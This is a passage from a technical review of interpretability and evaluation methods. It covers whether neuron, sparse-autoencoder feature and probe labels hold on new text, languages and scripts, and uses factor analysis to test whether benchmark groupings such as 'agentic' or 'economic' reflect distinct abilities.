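Within single collections, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a trend, but only 1.9% did so consistently in all four. That is still far more than the one in about 13 million expected by chance if the collections were independent. So BERT does have global directions, and they seem to concern mostly common words such as "can", "is" and "that". But only about one in fourteen of the trends found in one collection held in all four, and a researcher who had seen only Quora could not have told which ones.

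The annotators also contributed to the illusion. On the randomly drawn sets, where there was nothing to find beyond a collection's usual topics, a single annotator reported a pattern in 19 of 58 judgements. One of the six annotators averaged 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56. Unusual sentences also recurred in the top tens. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers repeated the analysis without the most distant 1% and then 10% of sentences.

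BERT dates from 2018, and the study used one activation per sentence from its last layer and examined two earlier layers only informally. The study's rates are therefore weak evidence about current models. Its controls are still worth copying, especially the random directions.

### Automatic labels in other languages and scripts

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to get units with a single meaning, whose labels should carry over better to new text. Many features change with the autoencoder's random seed, and a feature can also be reliable in one kind of text but unreliable in another. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts between the scripts without loss, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in script.

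Karne took 300 sentences from news, children's and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases, and native speakers checked the results. Karne tested Gemma-3-27B, using autoencoders with 16,384 features, recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence, and compared the sets of active features with the Jaccard index.

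Averaged over layers, the index was 0.73 when only the script of a Serbian sentence changed, 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 for the same sentence in Serbian and Russian. It was 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which share only their meaning, and 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Some features therefore respond to meaning across languages.

The test of labels started from such features. Karne collected pairs of a feature and a sentence in which the feature was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Another model read the features' labels and discarded those that described surface form instead of content. If a label such as "Olympic athletes" is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. For a version $c$, the miss rate is

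$$MR(c)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\left[i\notin F(s_c)\right],$$

where $P$ is the set of pairs, $s_c$ is version $c$ of sentence $s$, and $F(s_c)$ is the set of features active on it. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if feature $i$ is silent and 0 otherwise, so $MR$ is simply the share of pairs in which the feature misses.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
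|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average for the two Serbian versions is about four times the English figure but only twice the Russian one. Even these ratios overstate the effect of language, because Karne chose the features for being active on English and Russian versions of these same sentences, which favors those languages. He therefore treats the gap between languages as an upper bound.

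The comparison of the two scripts is much cleaner, because neither Serbian version was used to choose the features. If anything, the choice should have favoured Cyrillic, since Russian uses it too. At layer 53, the features failed to respond to the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as to the Latin one (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), but at layer 16 there was no detectable difference. The feature labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

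Karne suggests that features are least reliable on the forms of text a model has seen least in training. English accounts for roughly 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6% to 7% and Serbian for under 0.3%, and one estimate puts about 70% of Serbian usage in Latin script. The miss rates rise as these shares fall. But four forms of text are too few to establish the cause, and Karne did not vary the training data.

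Rewriting the labels would probably not have helped. Two labelling models of different strength led to almost the same ratio between the scripts, and a manual check found that the labels mostly fit the features' own top examples. The features simply had a narrower range than the labels suggested. However, the measurement covers only the last token, so a feature that responded to the skier earlier in the sentence would count as a miss. A feature would also count as a miss if a more general feature fired in its place. Some of the misses may therefore not mean that information was lost.

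### Looking for one concept in several datasets

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested one concept across different kinds of question, whereas Karne tested the same content in different languages. The concept was answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered at all. They compared two ways of detecting it inside Gemma 2. The first was a single autoencoder feature with a fitted scale and cutoff, and the second was a linear probe, a classifier that can use every number in the activation.

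They trained both on 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a public dataset of questions about passages, some of which the passage does not answer. They then applied both, unchanged, to four other datasets. IDK and BoolQ also contain questions about passages, with yes-or-no answers in BoolQ. The third dataset contained equations, some solvable and others unsolvable because they include an unknown variable. The fourth contained questions about whether the model knew the age of a named person, such as the actor Gerard Butler. The unanswerable versions used names that are not famous.

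In the middle-to-late layer where results were best, the linear probe reached an accuracy of about 0.9 on new SQuAD questions and the best features about 0.8. The ranking changed from one new dataset to the next:

- On the equations, the probe and several of the features did well. In an earlier layer they did considerably worse.
- On IDK, a few of the features matched the probe.
- On the questions about celebrities, a few features did well and the probe did badly.
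- On BoolQ, the features did badly.

One possible explanation for the celebrity result is that a probe trained on SQuAD to detect answerable questions learns to check whether the passage contains the answer. That check works on most reading questions. But no passage in the celebrity set gives the person's age, so the model can answer only from memory, and the check can't show which questions the model can answer. If this explanation is right, "the passage contains the answer" would be a more accurate label for the probe. Heindrich and colleagues did not test this directly.

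Probes trained from different random seeds pointed in nearly the same direction but varied a lot in how well they transferred. As with certified circuits, stability within one dataset did not guarantee success on another.

Heindrich and colleagues also found features in the earlier layer that worked well on BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions, but the standard search, run on SQuAD, had not picked them. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on other datasets. When the researchers trained on BoolQ instead, transfer was often much worse. BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair a question with the passage from a similar question, which is only one way a question can lack an answer.

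With 131,000 features to choose from, a few will fit any handful of datasets by luck, so finding a feature that works on every dataset does not show that a label holds. A tester who uses the new datasets to choose the feature needs to test it on another dataset that she did not use for that choice.

### The text that trained the autoencoder

The text used to train an autoencoder affects which features exist to be labelled. The dictionary has a limited number of directions, and training allocates them wherever they most reduce the error in rebuilding activations. A distinction that is rare in the training text therefore gets a poor direction or none. Heindrich and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2024), who used features to detect questions about biological weapons. The features were competitive with ordinary probes, but a mismatch in format alone between the data for the model, the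 autoencoder and the classifier could degrade them.

Sparse autoencoders are usually trained on web text or on text from another model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, argue that such text may lie outside what the model under study handles well, and that the autoencoder may then learn "fake features", which misrepresent the model's activations. They instead train it on text that the model itself generates. These autoencoders had a lower share of fake features in five of seven models. They also found that autoencoders trained on instruction data closer to the model's own distribution were more stable across seeds.

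This remedy suits questions about what a model does when it writes. It is less clearly suited to a feature that has to detect something in user input, because a model's own output may contain few of the misspellings, pasted logs and mixed languages found there. Anyone using the label should know what text the dictionary was trained on and what text the labelling model was given.

### Probes trained on synthetic conversations

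Unlike an autoencoder feature, a probe gets its label before it is trained. The researcher decides what the probe should detect, collects examples with and without that property, and fits a classifier to the activations. The classifier may instead learn some other difference between the two sets of examples.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of probe on synthetic conversations to detect a broad category. They defined a conversation as high-stakes if the text indicates that it might lead to significant harm. The probes generalized well to real-world datasets, where they performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task, using roughly a millionth of the compute. McKenzie and colleagues propose using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful conversations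 to a monitor that needs more compute.

Such a transfer is more impressive when the real conversations differ more from the synthetic ones used to train the probe. A tester can measure this difference, as for any new inputs, by comparing length and the average log-probability per token, $s$, which researchers often report as perplexity, $e^{-s}$. If the average $s$ is 0.7 lower for the real conversations than for the synthetic ones, the typical perplexity of the real conversations is about twice as high.

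The contrast with answerability may come partly from the concepts themselves. Real and invented conversations about a medical emergency probably share many words, while an unsolvable equation and a passage that omits a date share almost none. Heindrich and colleagues similarly describe the biological weapons detector's task as mostly lexical. If this is right, the high-stakes probes should do worst on dangerous conversations that use harmless words, and testing them on such conversations would show how much their success depends on vocabulary.

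### The claim that neurons are mostly clean

The BERT study and the work on sparse autoencoders both encouraged the view that a network packs unrelated concepts into each neuron. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped establish that view, rejected it in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, he estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar exercise on GPT-2 XL, an old model with 307,200 neurons. Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of them in 2023, and he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

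Two other papers report similar results. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits.

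These findings contradict the BERT study less than they seem to, because "neuron" means something different in each. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the 768 numbers of an activation, and a network can store information along any combination of those. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL are inside its MLPs, 6,400 in each of 48 layers, and each applies a nonlinear function to a single weighted sum of its inputs. This nonlinearity favors individually meaningful MLP neurons during training, and nothing comparable favors individually meaningful coordinates of the activation. That difference probably also explains why random directions did as well as single coordinates in BERT.

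Cammarata also labels neurons differently. When a neuron's top examples look unrelated, he looks for a more general description that covers them all. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that neurons mix unrelated things arbitrarily. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. In a language model, he found a neuron that responded to the letters "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali both revealed words with "pr". Someone labelling that neuron separately on English prose, web addresses and Bengali would have written three labels, much as the BERT annotators did, but one description covers all three.

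An imaginative reader can find something in common among almost any set of inputs that activate a neuron. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin, and explains the list by saying that Italy makes them all. Other explanations would fit the same list, so this one has to be tested by predicting responses to new inputs, such as a strong response to Italian ceramics and none to a red sports car from Germany. The V-shape description has passed a test of this kind. The neuron it describes also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

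Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with several meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The definition affects how many neurons count as having a single meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that neurons have several meanings, and breaks a neuron's responses into small conditions, which it groups by similarity. It may divide one neuron's responses into contextual causation and prepositional usage and explain each separately, while an auditor following Cammarata's approach would look for one job behind both. The percentages for 2023 and 2026 also come from different tools, models and standards, and Mowshowitz warns against reading them as a jump from 1.7% to 90% on one scale.

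The figures don't show whether neurons keep the same main job on new inputs. The excerpts and both press reports give one rate per model and don't compare collections of text. A neuron could have one main job in the text used for the audit and another in text the audit left out, which is how the BERT illusion arose. Cammarata himself calls the audit preliminary, and the missing controls are simple. An auditor would label the same neurons separately on, for example, novels, computer code and customer emails, and would apply the same standard to random directions without knowing which was which. The claim would be strong if 90% of neurons but only 30% of random directions had one main job. If both rates were 90%, the result would reflect the auditor's ingenuity in finding a main job for any direction.

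### Checking a label

A label is a prediction about which inputs activate a unit, so testing it requires both inputs that should activate the unit and inputs that should not. In an invented example, a company wants to count refund requests using a feature automatically labelled "customer asks for a refund". The labelling model was given only English reviews from one website, so a researcher tests the label on messages the company receives.

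Before she runs anything, she writes down what the label predicts, including for awkward cases such as a customer who asks about the refund policy without wanting a refund. She also sets the activation above which she will count the feature as active.

Next she collects test inputs from several sources and pairs each one that should activate the feature with a similar one that should not.

| Source | Should activate | Should not activate |
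|---|---|---|
| Emails | "I'd like my money back for the broken kettle" | "The kettle broke, please send a new one" |
| Chat messages | "can u reverse the charge" | "can u reverse the order of the names" |
| Messages in Spanish | "Quiero que me devuelvan el dinero" (I want my money back) | "Quiero cambiar la talla" (I want to change the size) |
| News articles | A quoted passenger demanding the price of her ticket | "The state will send out tax refunds in May" |

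None of the positive examples contains the word "refund", but one of the negative examples does. If the feature responds to the word and not to the request, this set will show that, while a random sample of emails might not. Paraphrases and translations should be written by people, or by a model and then checked by a native speaker, as in Karne's study, where the validators accepted only 70.7% of the Serbian paraphrases without changes.

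For each source, she reports the share of requests that activate the feature and the share of other messages that do. An average over the sources would hide a complete failure in Spanish behind good results in English. With 100 requests per source and a hit rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a large drop but too large to rank sources with similar rates.

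Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on how common real requests are. If $p$ is the share of messages that are refund requests, $r$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then the share of active messages that really are requests is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

A feature's label can be a fair description and still be useless for counting. Suppose one message in 200 is a request, and a feature labelled "request" is active on 80% of requests and 2% of other messages. Only $0.004/0.0239$, or about 17%, of the messages that activate the feature are then requests. If it were active on only 0.1% of other messages, the figure would be 80%.

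The hand-made pairs test only the situations she thought of, so she also runs the model on a large sample of the company's messages. She sorts them by activation into five bands and reads some from each, because the ten most active messages may fit the label when the moderately active ones do not. A colleague then judges the messages she read, mixed with others picked using a random direction or at random, without knowing how each was picked. If the colleague finds refund requests about as often among the messages from the random direction as among hers, the label has no support, even if the top examples fit it well.

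## Testing whether groups of benchmarks measure distinct abilities

Developers often report benchmarks under headings such as maths, reasoning or agentic work (tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps). Such a heading implies that the benchmarks belong together and that it describes what they share. Researchers usually test the grouping with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for intelligence tests more than a century ago. It needs only a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

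### How factor analysis works

The basic formula is

$$x_{ij}=\tau_j+\lambda_j f_i+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $j$. The factor $f_i$ stands for the model's unobserved ability, on a scale where the average model has 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The intercept $\tau_j$ is the expected score of an average model, the loading $\lambda_j$ is the number of points that one unit of ability adds, and the error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else. If a test has an intercept of 60 and a loading of 10, a model with an ability of 1 should score 70. If it scores 74, the error is 4. When researchers assume several factors, each has its own loadings and adds its own term to the formula.

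Researchers infer the factors from the correlations between tests. If two tests share only one factor, their correlation equals the product of their standardised loadings on it, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Software looks for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations. If some tests correlate more strongly than one factor can explain, another factor may account for the difference.

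An invented example has five maths tests and five reading tests. The correlation is 0.8 between tests of the same kind and 0.6 between tests of different kinds. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix divide the total variance (10, one unit for each test) among uncorrelated directions. The largest eigenvalue, 7.2, corresponds to the average over all ten tests, and the next, 1.2, corresponds to the gap between maths and reading. The other eight are 0.2 each.

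The researcher then needs a rule for how many directions count as factors. Kaiser's rule keeps every eigenvalue above 1, so it gives two factors. Parallel analysis compares each eigenvalue with those from random tables of the same size, and usually keeps it only if it exceeds 95% of them. With 100 models, the second eigenvalue would have to exceed about 1.5, so parallel analysis gives one factor. With 4,000 models, the threshold is only slightly above 1, so it gives two. If the correlation between maths and reading tests rose to 0.7, the eigenvalue for the gap between them would fall to 0.7 and both rules would give one factor, although tests of the same kind would still correlate more strongly than tests of different kinds.

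The researcher names each factor after the tests with the highest loadings, so the name is a guess about what those tests have in common.

### Counts from one to eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of tests. They used the Hull method, which balances fit against the number of factors, and found three factors. They named these comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting the next word. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a fit index where psychologists usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis assigned 25 of the 27 tasks to the same factor as the first analysis did. Both analyses used the same models and tasks, so their agreement does not show that the factors would reappear with other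 tests.

The factors' names also fit their tasks only loosely. The tasks with the highest loadings on the reasoning factor included the social-bias test BBQ and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Two tasks that the researchers had classed as deductive reasoning loaded only weakly on that factor. Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ and reasoning benchmarks rank models similarly.

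Other studies found different numbers of factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to fit factors from a theory of human cognition to the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), this did not work, and they settled on a general factor that influences every test plus a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Kearns analysed 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and reasoning problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) both used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Zhu also describes a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors.

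| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factors set in advance, then revised | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
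| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis or Kaiser's rule | 1 |
| Zhu, same data | 96 | 12 | Bayesian information criterion | 4 |

The last two rows show the effect of the rule alone. The Bayesian information criterion rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. On a table with one very strong factor, it tends to keep other factors that explain little of the variance.

The sample of models also matters. With 4,395 models, as in Kearns's study, even a small eigenvalue can easily pass parallel analysis. But many models on public leaderboards are adapted versions of one another, and Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591 partly to remove redundant ones. Near-copies share chance quirks in their scores, so a pattern that looks reliable across thousands of models may come from a few families.

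The choice of tests may matter most. Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in their ten benchmarks, with every benchmark loading above 0.76, and concluded that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. When they gave models a set of visual puzzles from human intelligence testing, the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. They tested at most ten models this way, and with ten the 95% interval would run from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the result doesn't settle whether the puzzles measure a separate ability. Still, a factor analysis of ten text benchmarks could not have found a visual ability, because none of the ten would have measured it.

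### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a standard test for whether a factor model found in one group of people applies to another, such as speakers of another language. They fit the model in both groups and check three conditions, each stricter than the last, which together are called measurement invariance.

| Condition | What has to match | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Equal structure | The same tests load on the same factors | Using the same names for the factors |
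| Equal loadings | One unit of ability adds the same number of points to a test | Comparing how strongly the ability relates to other things |
| Equal intercepts | People of equal ability have the same expected score | Comparing the groups' average ability |

The same conditions apply to groups of models. Suppose some developers' models were trained on the questions in a maths test. The test might have a loading of 10 for all models but an intercept of 66 for these models and 60 for the others. Maths ability would still raise the score by the same amount in both groups, but the first group's average would include six extra points that do not reflect ability. Kearns and Zhu each estimated one set of loadings for all their models, so their results do not show whether the loadings differ between developers.

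A tester who wants to know whether a category holds on new inputs has the opposite problem, because the models stay the same and the tests change. A loading belongs to a particular test, so there is nothing to compare unless every old test has a counterpart in the new set, for example a version that somebody wrote by the same procedure. All the models then take both sets, A and B, and the tester fits

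$$x^{A}_{ij}=\tau^{A}_j+\lambda^{A}_j f^{A}_i+\varepsilon^{A}_{ij},\qquad x^{B}_{ij}=\tau^{B}_j+\lambda^{B}_j f^{B}_i+\varepsilon^{B}_{ij},$$

where $j$ now stands for a pair of counterparts. Each model has an ability estimate from each set, which adds a requirement that has no equivalent in the comparison of groups: $f^A$ and $f^B$ should have a correlation close to 1. After that, the tester checks whether the paired loadings match, and then the paired intercepts. Since the same models took both sets, she can give the factor a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both, and any difference in loadings or intercepts then belongs to the tests.

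The comparison requires raw scores, because standardising each set separately makes every intercept zero. The errors of two counterparts may also be correlated, because both versions share a format that suits some models. Unless the fitted model allows for this correlation, the shared format will look like shared ability.

In Gill and colleagues' study of the reading test DROP, every model scored higher on the model-written version, but the order of the models stayed the same. That looks like a similar factor with higher intercepts, which suggests that one condition may hold while another fails, although five models are too few to fit the equations. If the new tests have no counterparts in the original set, the tester can check only the correlation between the two factors. This can show whether the two sets rank models alike, but not whether a score of 70 means the same on both.

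### Adjusting for model size

Larger language models do better on nearly everything, so a general factor might reflect little more than the range of model sizes in the sample. Similarly, in a school with pupils from six to sixteen, arithmetic and spelling scores would be correlated even if they were unrelated among pupils of the same age, because older pupils do better at both. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

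Kearns found that scores on the 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard had an average correlation of 0.64. He then fitted a curve predicting each subtask's score from model size and correlated the residuals, which gave an average of 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the overlap between subtasks, but most of it remains among models of similar size.

He next fitted an ordinary factor model with five factors. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, the part of the variance that tests share. Its scores tracked model size fairly closely ($R^2=0.474$, meaning that size explains about 47% of the variation). His alternative, which he calls the structured capabilities model, lets size influence each ability:

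$$f_{ik}=w_k\log n_i+u_{ik}.$$

Here $f_{ik}$ is model $i$'s ability $k$, $n_i$ is its number of parameters, $w_k$ is the effect of size on that ability, and $u_{ik}$ is the part that size does not explain. Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy on a multiple-choice test rises with size along an S-shaped curve that starts at chance. In this model the largest factor accounted for only 41% of the common variance, and the next two for 36% and 14%. He concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size.

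The figures support that conclusion less well than they seem to. Kearns also fitted a version that transforms the scores but leaves out model size, and its largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because of the transformation, and including size made almost no difference to the shares. The remaining factors may partly reflect difficulty. Performance on the tasks associated with the first factor starts to rise in fairly small models, while performance on those associated with the third rises mostly in the largest. Scores on tasks that become solvable at the same model size will be correlated whether or not the tasks require the same ability.

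Kearns also tested how well the abilities predict scores. He withheld one subtask at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Using the 80% of models that scored lowest on the withheld subtask, he fitted the relationship between those abilities and scores on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. He compared these predictions with ones from principal components, which summarise scores without separating out test-specific error, and with ones from size alone.

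| Method | Mean squared error on the top 20% (transformed scores) |
|---|---|
| Abilities from the structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Separating size from ability clearly gave better predictions than using size alone, but its advantage over principal components is much less certain. Kearns's model predicted 12 of the 19 subtasks better than principal components did, but about 70% of the difference in average error comes from a single subtask, about the order of events in a person's day, on which both methods did badly. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637 from a test that treats the two columns of errors as unrelated. A paired test is more suitable because both methods predicted the same subtasks, and on the published errors it gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant. The withheld subtasks are also only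 a mild change of inputs, since they come from the same benchmark as the others and use the same multiple-choice format.

### Economic benchmarks on a current leaderboard

Developers often don't publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on July 6, 2026, which listed 548 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons. Zhu removed benchmarks and configurations with too few scores, leaving 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks (GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking) are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or agentic tasks. The main analyses used the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

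Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and pass marks only 59 minutes before collecting the data, and the evidence for the timing is a computer's file records.

| Hypothesis | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Pass |
| The dominant factor tracks release date | $R^2$ of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | Pass |
| Adjusting for date shrinks its share | A fall of at least 15 points | 14.9 points, to 59.6% | Narrow fail |
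| Economic benchmarks form their own factor after the adjustment | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | It keeps one general factor | Fail |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The 95% interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), three clear improvements | Pass with linear methods |

The share of common variance comes from a model with three factors, since a single factor would account for all of it by definition. The failure on the third hypothesis means little, because the interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, and the fall was 24.1 points with one row per model instead of one per setting. Zhu had also based the pass mark of 15 on a misreading of Kearns's drop from 72% to 41% as an effect of model size. Adjusting for release date removes real progress along with anything spurious,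 because newer models have better data and training methods.

When Zhu kept three factors despite the rule, the four economic benchmarks did load on the same one, at 0.50 to 1.01. But Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, also loaded on that factor, at 0.82. So did AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalizes made-up answers, at 0.69. "Economic" is therefore a doubtful name even for this weaker grouping.

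Zhu tested prediction by withholding one benchmark at a time (leave-one-benchmark-out prediction). To predict GDPval, Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five parts. Zhu estimated three factors from the other eleven benchmarks on four of the parts, fitted a model that predicts GDPval scores from those factors, and applied it to the remaining part. It is important to estimate the factors anew each time because factors estimated from all 96 configurations would contain information about the ones being predicted. The rival method used only each configuration's average score on the eleven benchmarks.

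The average explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the three factors reduced the average's mean squared error by about a sixth, or 0.037 on scores with a variance of 1. The reduction was almost the same (0.038) with one row per model. The error also fell with every number of factors from two to five, and fell most with four and five.

These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method. A similar linear method, the elastic net, gave a gain of 0.036. Two methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result: their errors were 0.23 and 0.18 higher with the factors than with the average. Zhu's plan had not specified a method. Ridge was chosen because it had the lowest error both with the average and with the factors, which is a reasonable criterion because it does not depend on which of the two predicts better. The trees probably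 did worse with the factors because a model's general level is a weighted sum of all three. A linear method can learn this sum directly, but a tree splits on one factor at a time and has to approximate the sum in steps, which is hard with 96 examples.

### Why one factor and several can both be right

When the ten invented tests have a correlation of 0.8 within each kind and 0.7 between kinds, both rules keep a single factor. Maths and reading still differ slightly, and separating them improves predictions. The average of the other nine tests explains 71.7% of the variance in one maths test. Using the averages of the other four maths tests and the five reading tests as two separate predictors explains 75.9%, because the researcher can give more weight to the maths tests.

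Zhu's explanation is similar. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it exceeds what random data produce, while a predictor only has to help slightly and consistently. In Zhu's table, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. That threshold is very high for this kind of data. The twelve eigenvalues add up to 12, so the last eleven total only 2.47, and the second would have to be 64% of that to pass. At 0.91, it is four times the average of the eleven. Finding one factor by this rule is therefore weak evidence that the benchmarks measure only one thing.

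The gain in prediction is not evidence for an economic ability either, because Zhu found that the three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 0.048. The twelve benchmarks measure more than one thing, but the differences among them do not match the division between economic and other tests. Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks in the data when withholding one, along with Terminal-Bench Hard, a close relative of Terminal-Bench v2.1. Withholding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test, as Zhu acknowledges.

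Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a candidate for the extra dimension. The research organisation applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks from 2023 onwards. The largest component explained about half the variance and gave positive weight to the benchmarks listed for it, so it looks like general capability. The second component was only borderline significant in parallel analysis. It gave positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

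Epoch AI suggests that this dimension reflects what Anthropic chose to work on. It says the scores would have one dominant component if models had a single deep ability that improved everything, but also if the abilities were separate and developers paid to improve each of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation.

If the pattern comes from a developer's priorities, then "agentic" benchmarks group together partly because one company trained for them. A rival that invested in both agents and mathematics would weaken the grouping without any change in the tests. Many models also had no score on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with the scores of similar models, which may have made models' profiles look more alike than they are. A researcher could check the grouping by leaving out one developer at a time.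 If it reflects a distinct ability, it should reappear without the Claude models.

### Removing an ability from the model

Two abilities that always improve together look like a single ability in benchmark scores. A researcher with access to a model's weights can try to damage one ability and measure which benchmark scores fall. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmark Profiling* with ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including deductive reasoning, long-term knowledge and temporal reasoning.

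They had the model o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Ten people with at least a bachelor's degree labelled a sample, and chose the intended ability for 92.2% of the questions. For each ability, Kim and colleagues then scored every weight $\theta_j$ in the model by

$$I_j\approx\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|,$$

which estimates how much the loss $L$ on those questions would change if the weight were zero. They set the top 1.024% of the MLP weights to zero and ran the damaged model on ten existing benchmarks. They spared the attention weights, because removing those too left the model incoherent and cut its accuracy on maths word problems from 77% to about 10%.

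The Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappears:

$$\text{AIS}=\frac{P_{\text{intact}}-P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{intact}}-P_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $P$ is accuracy. A score of 1 would mean that the damaged model only guesses, and a score of 0 that the damage made no difference. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on benchmarks whose names or purposes point to one of the ten abilities.

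| Benchmark | Expected ability | Its score | Its rank among ten | Ability with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | Joint 6th | Long-term knowledge (0.091) |
| LogiQA (logic) | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | 5th | Commonsense and temporal reasoning (0.033 each) |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | 2nd | Quantitative reasoning (0.069) |
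| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense and causal reasoning | 0.026 | Joint last | Inductive reasoning (0.064) |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | 4th | Spatial reasoning (0.094) |

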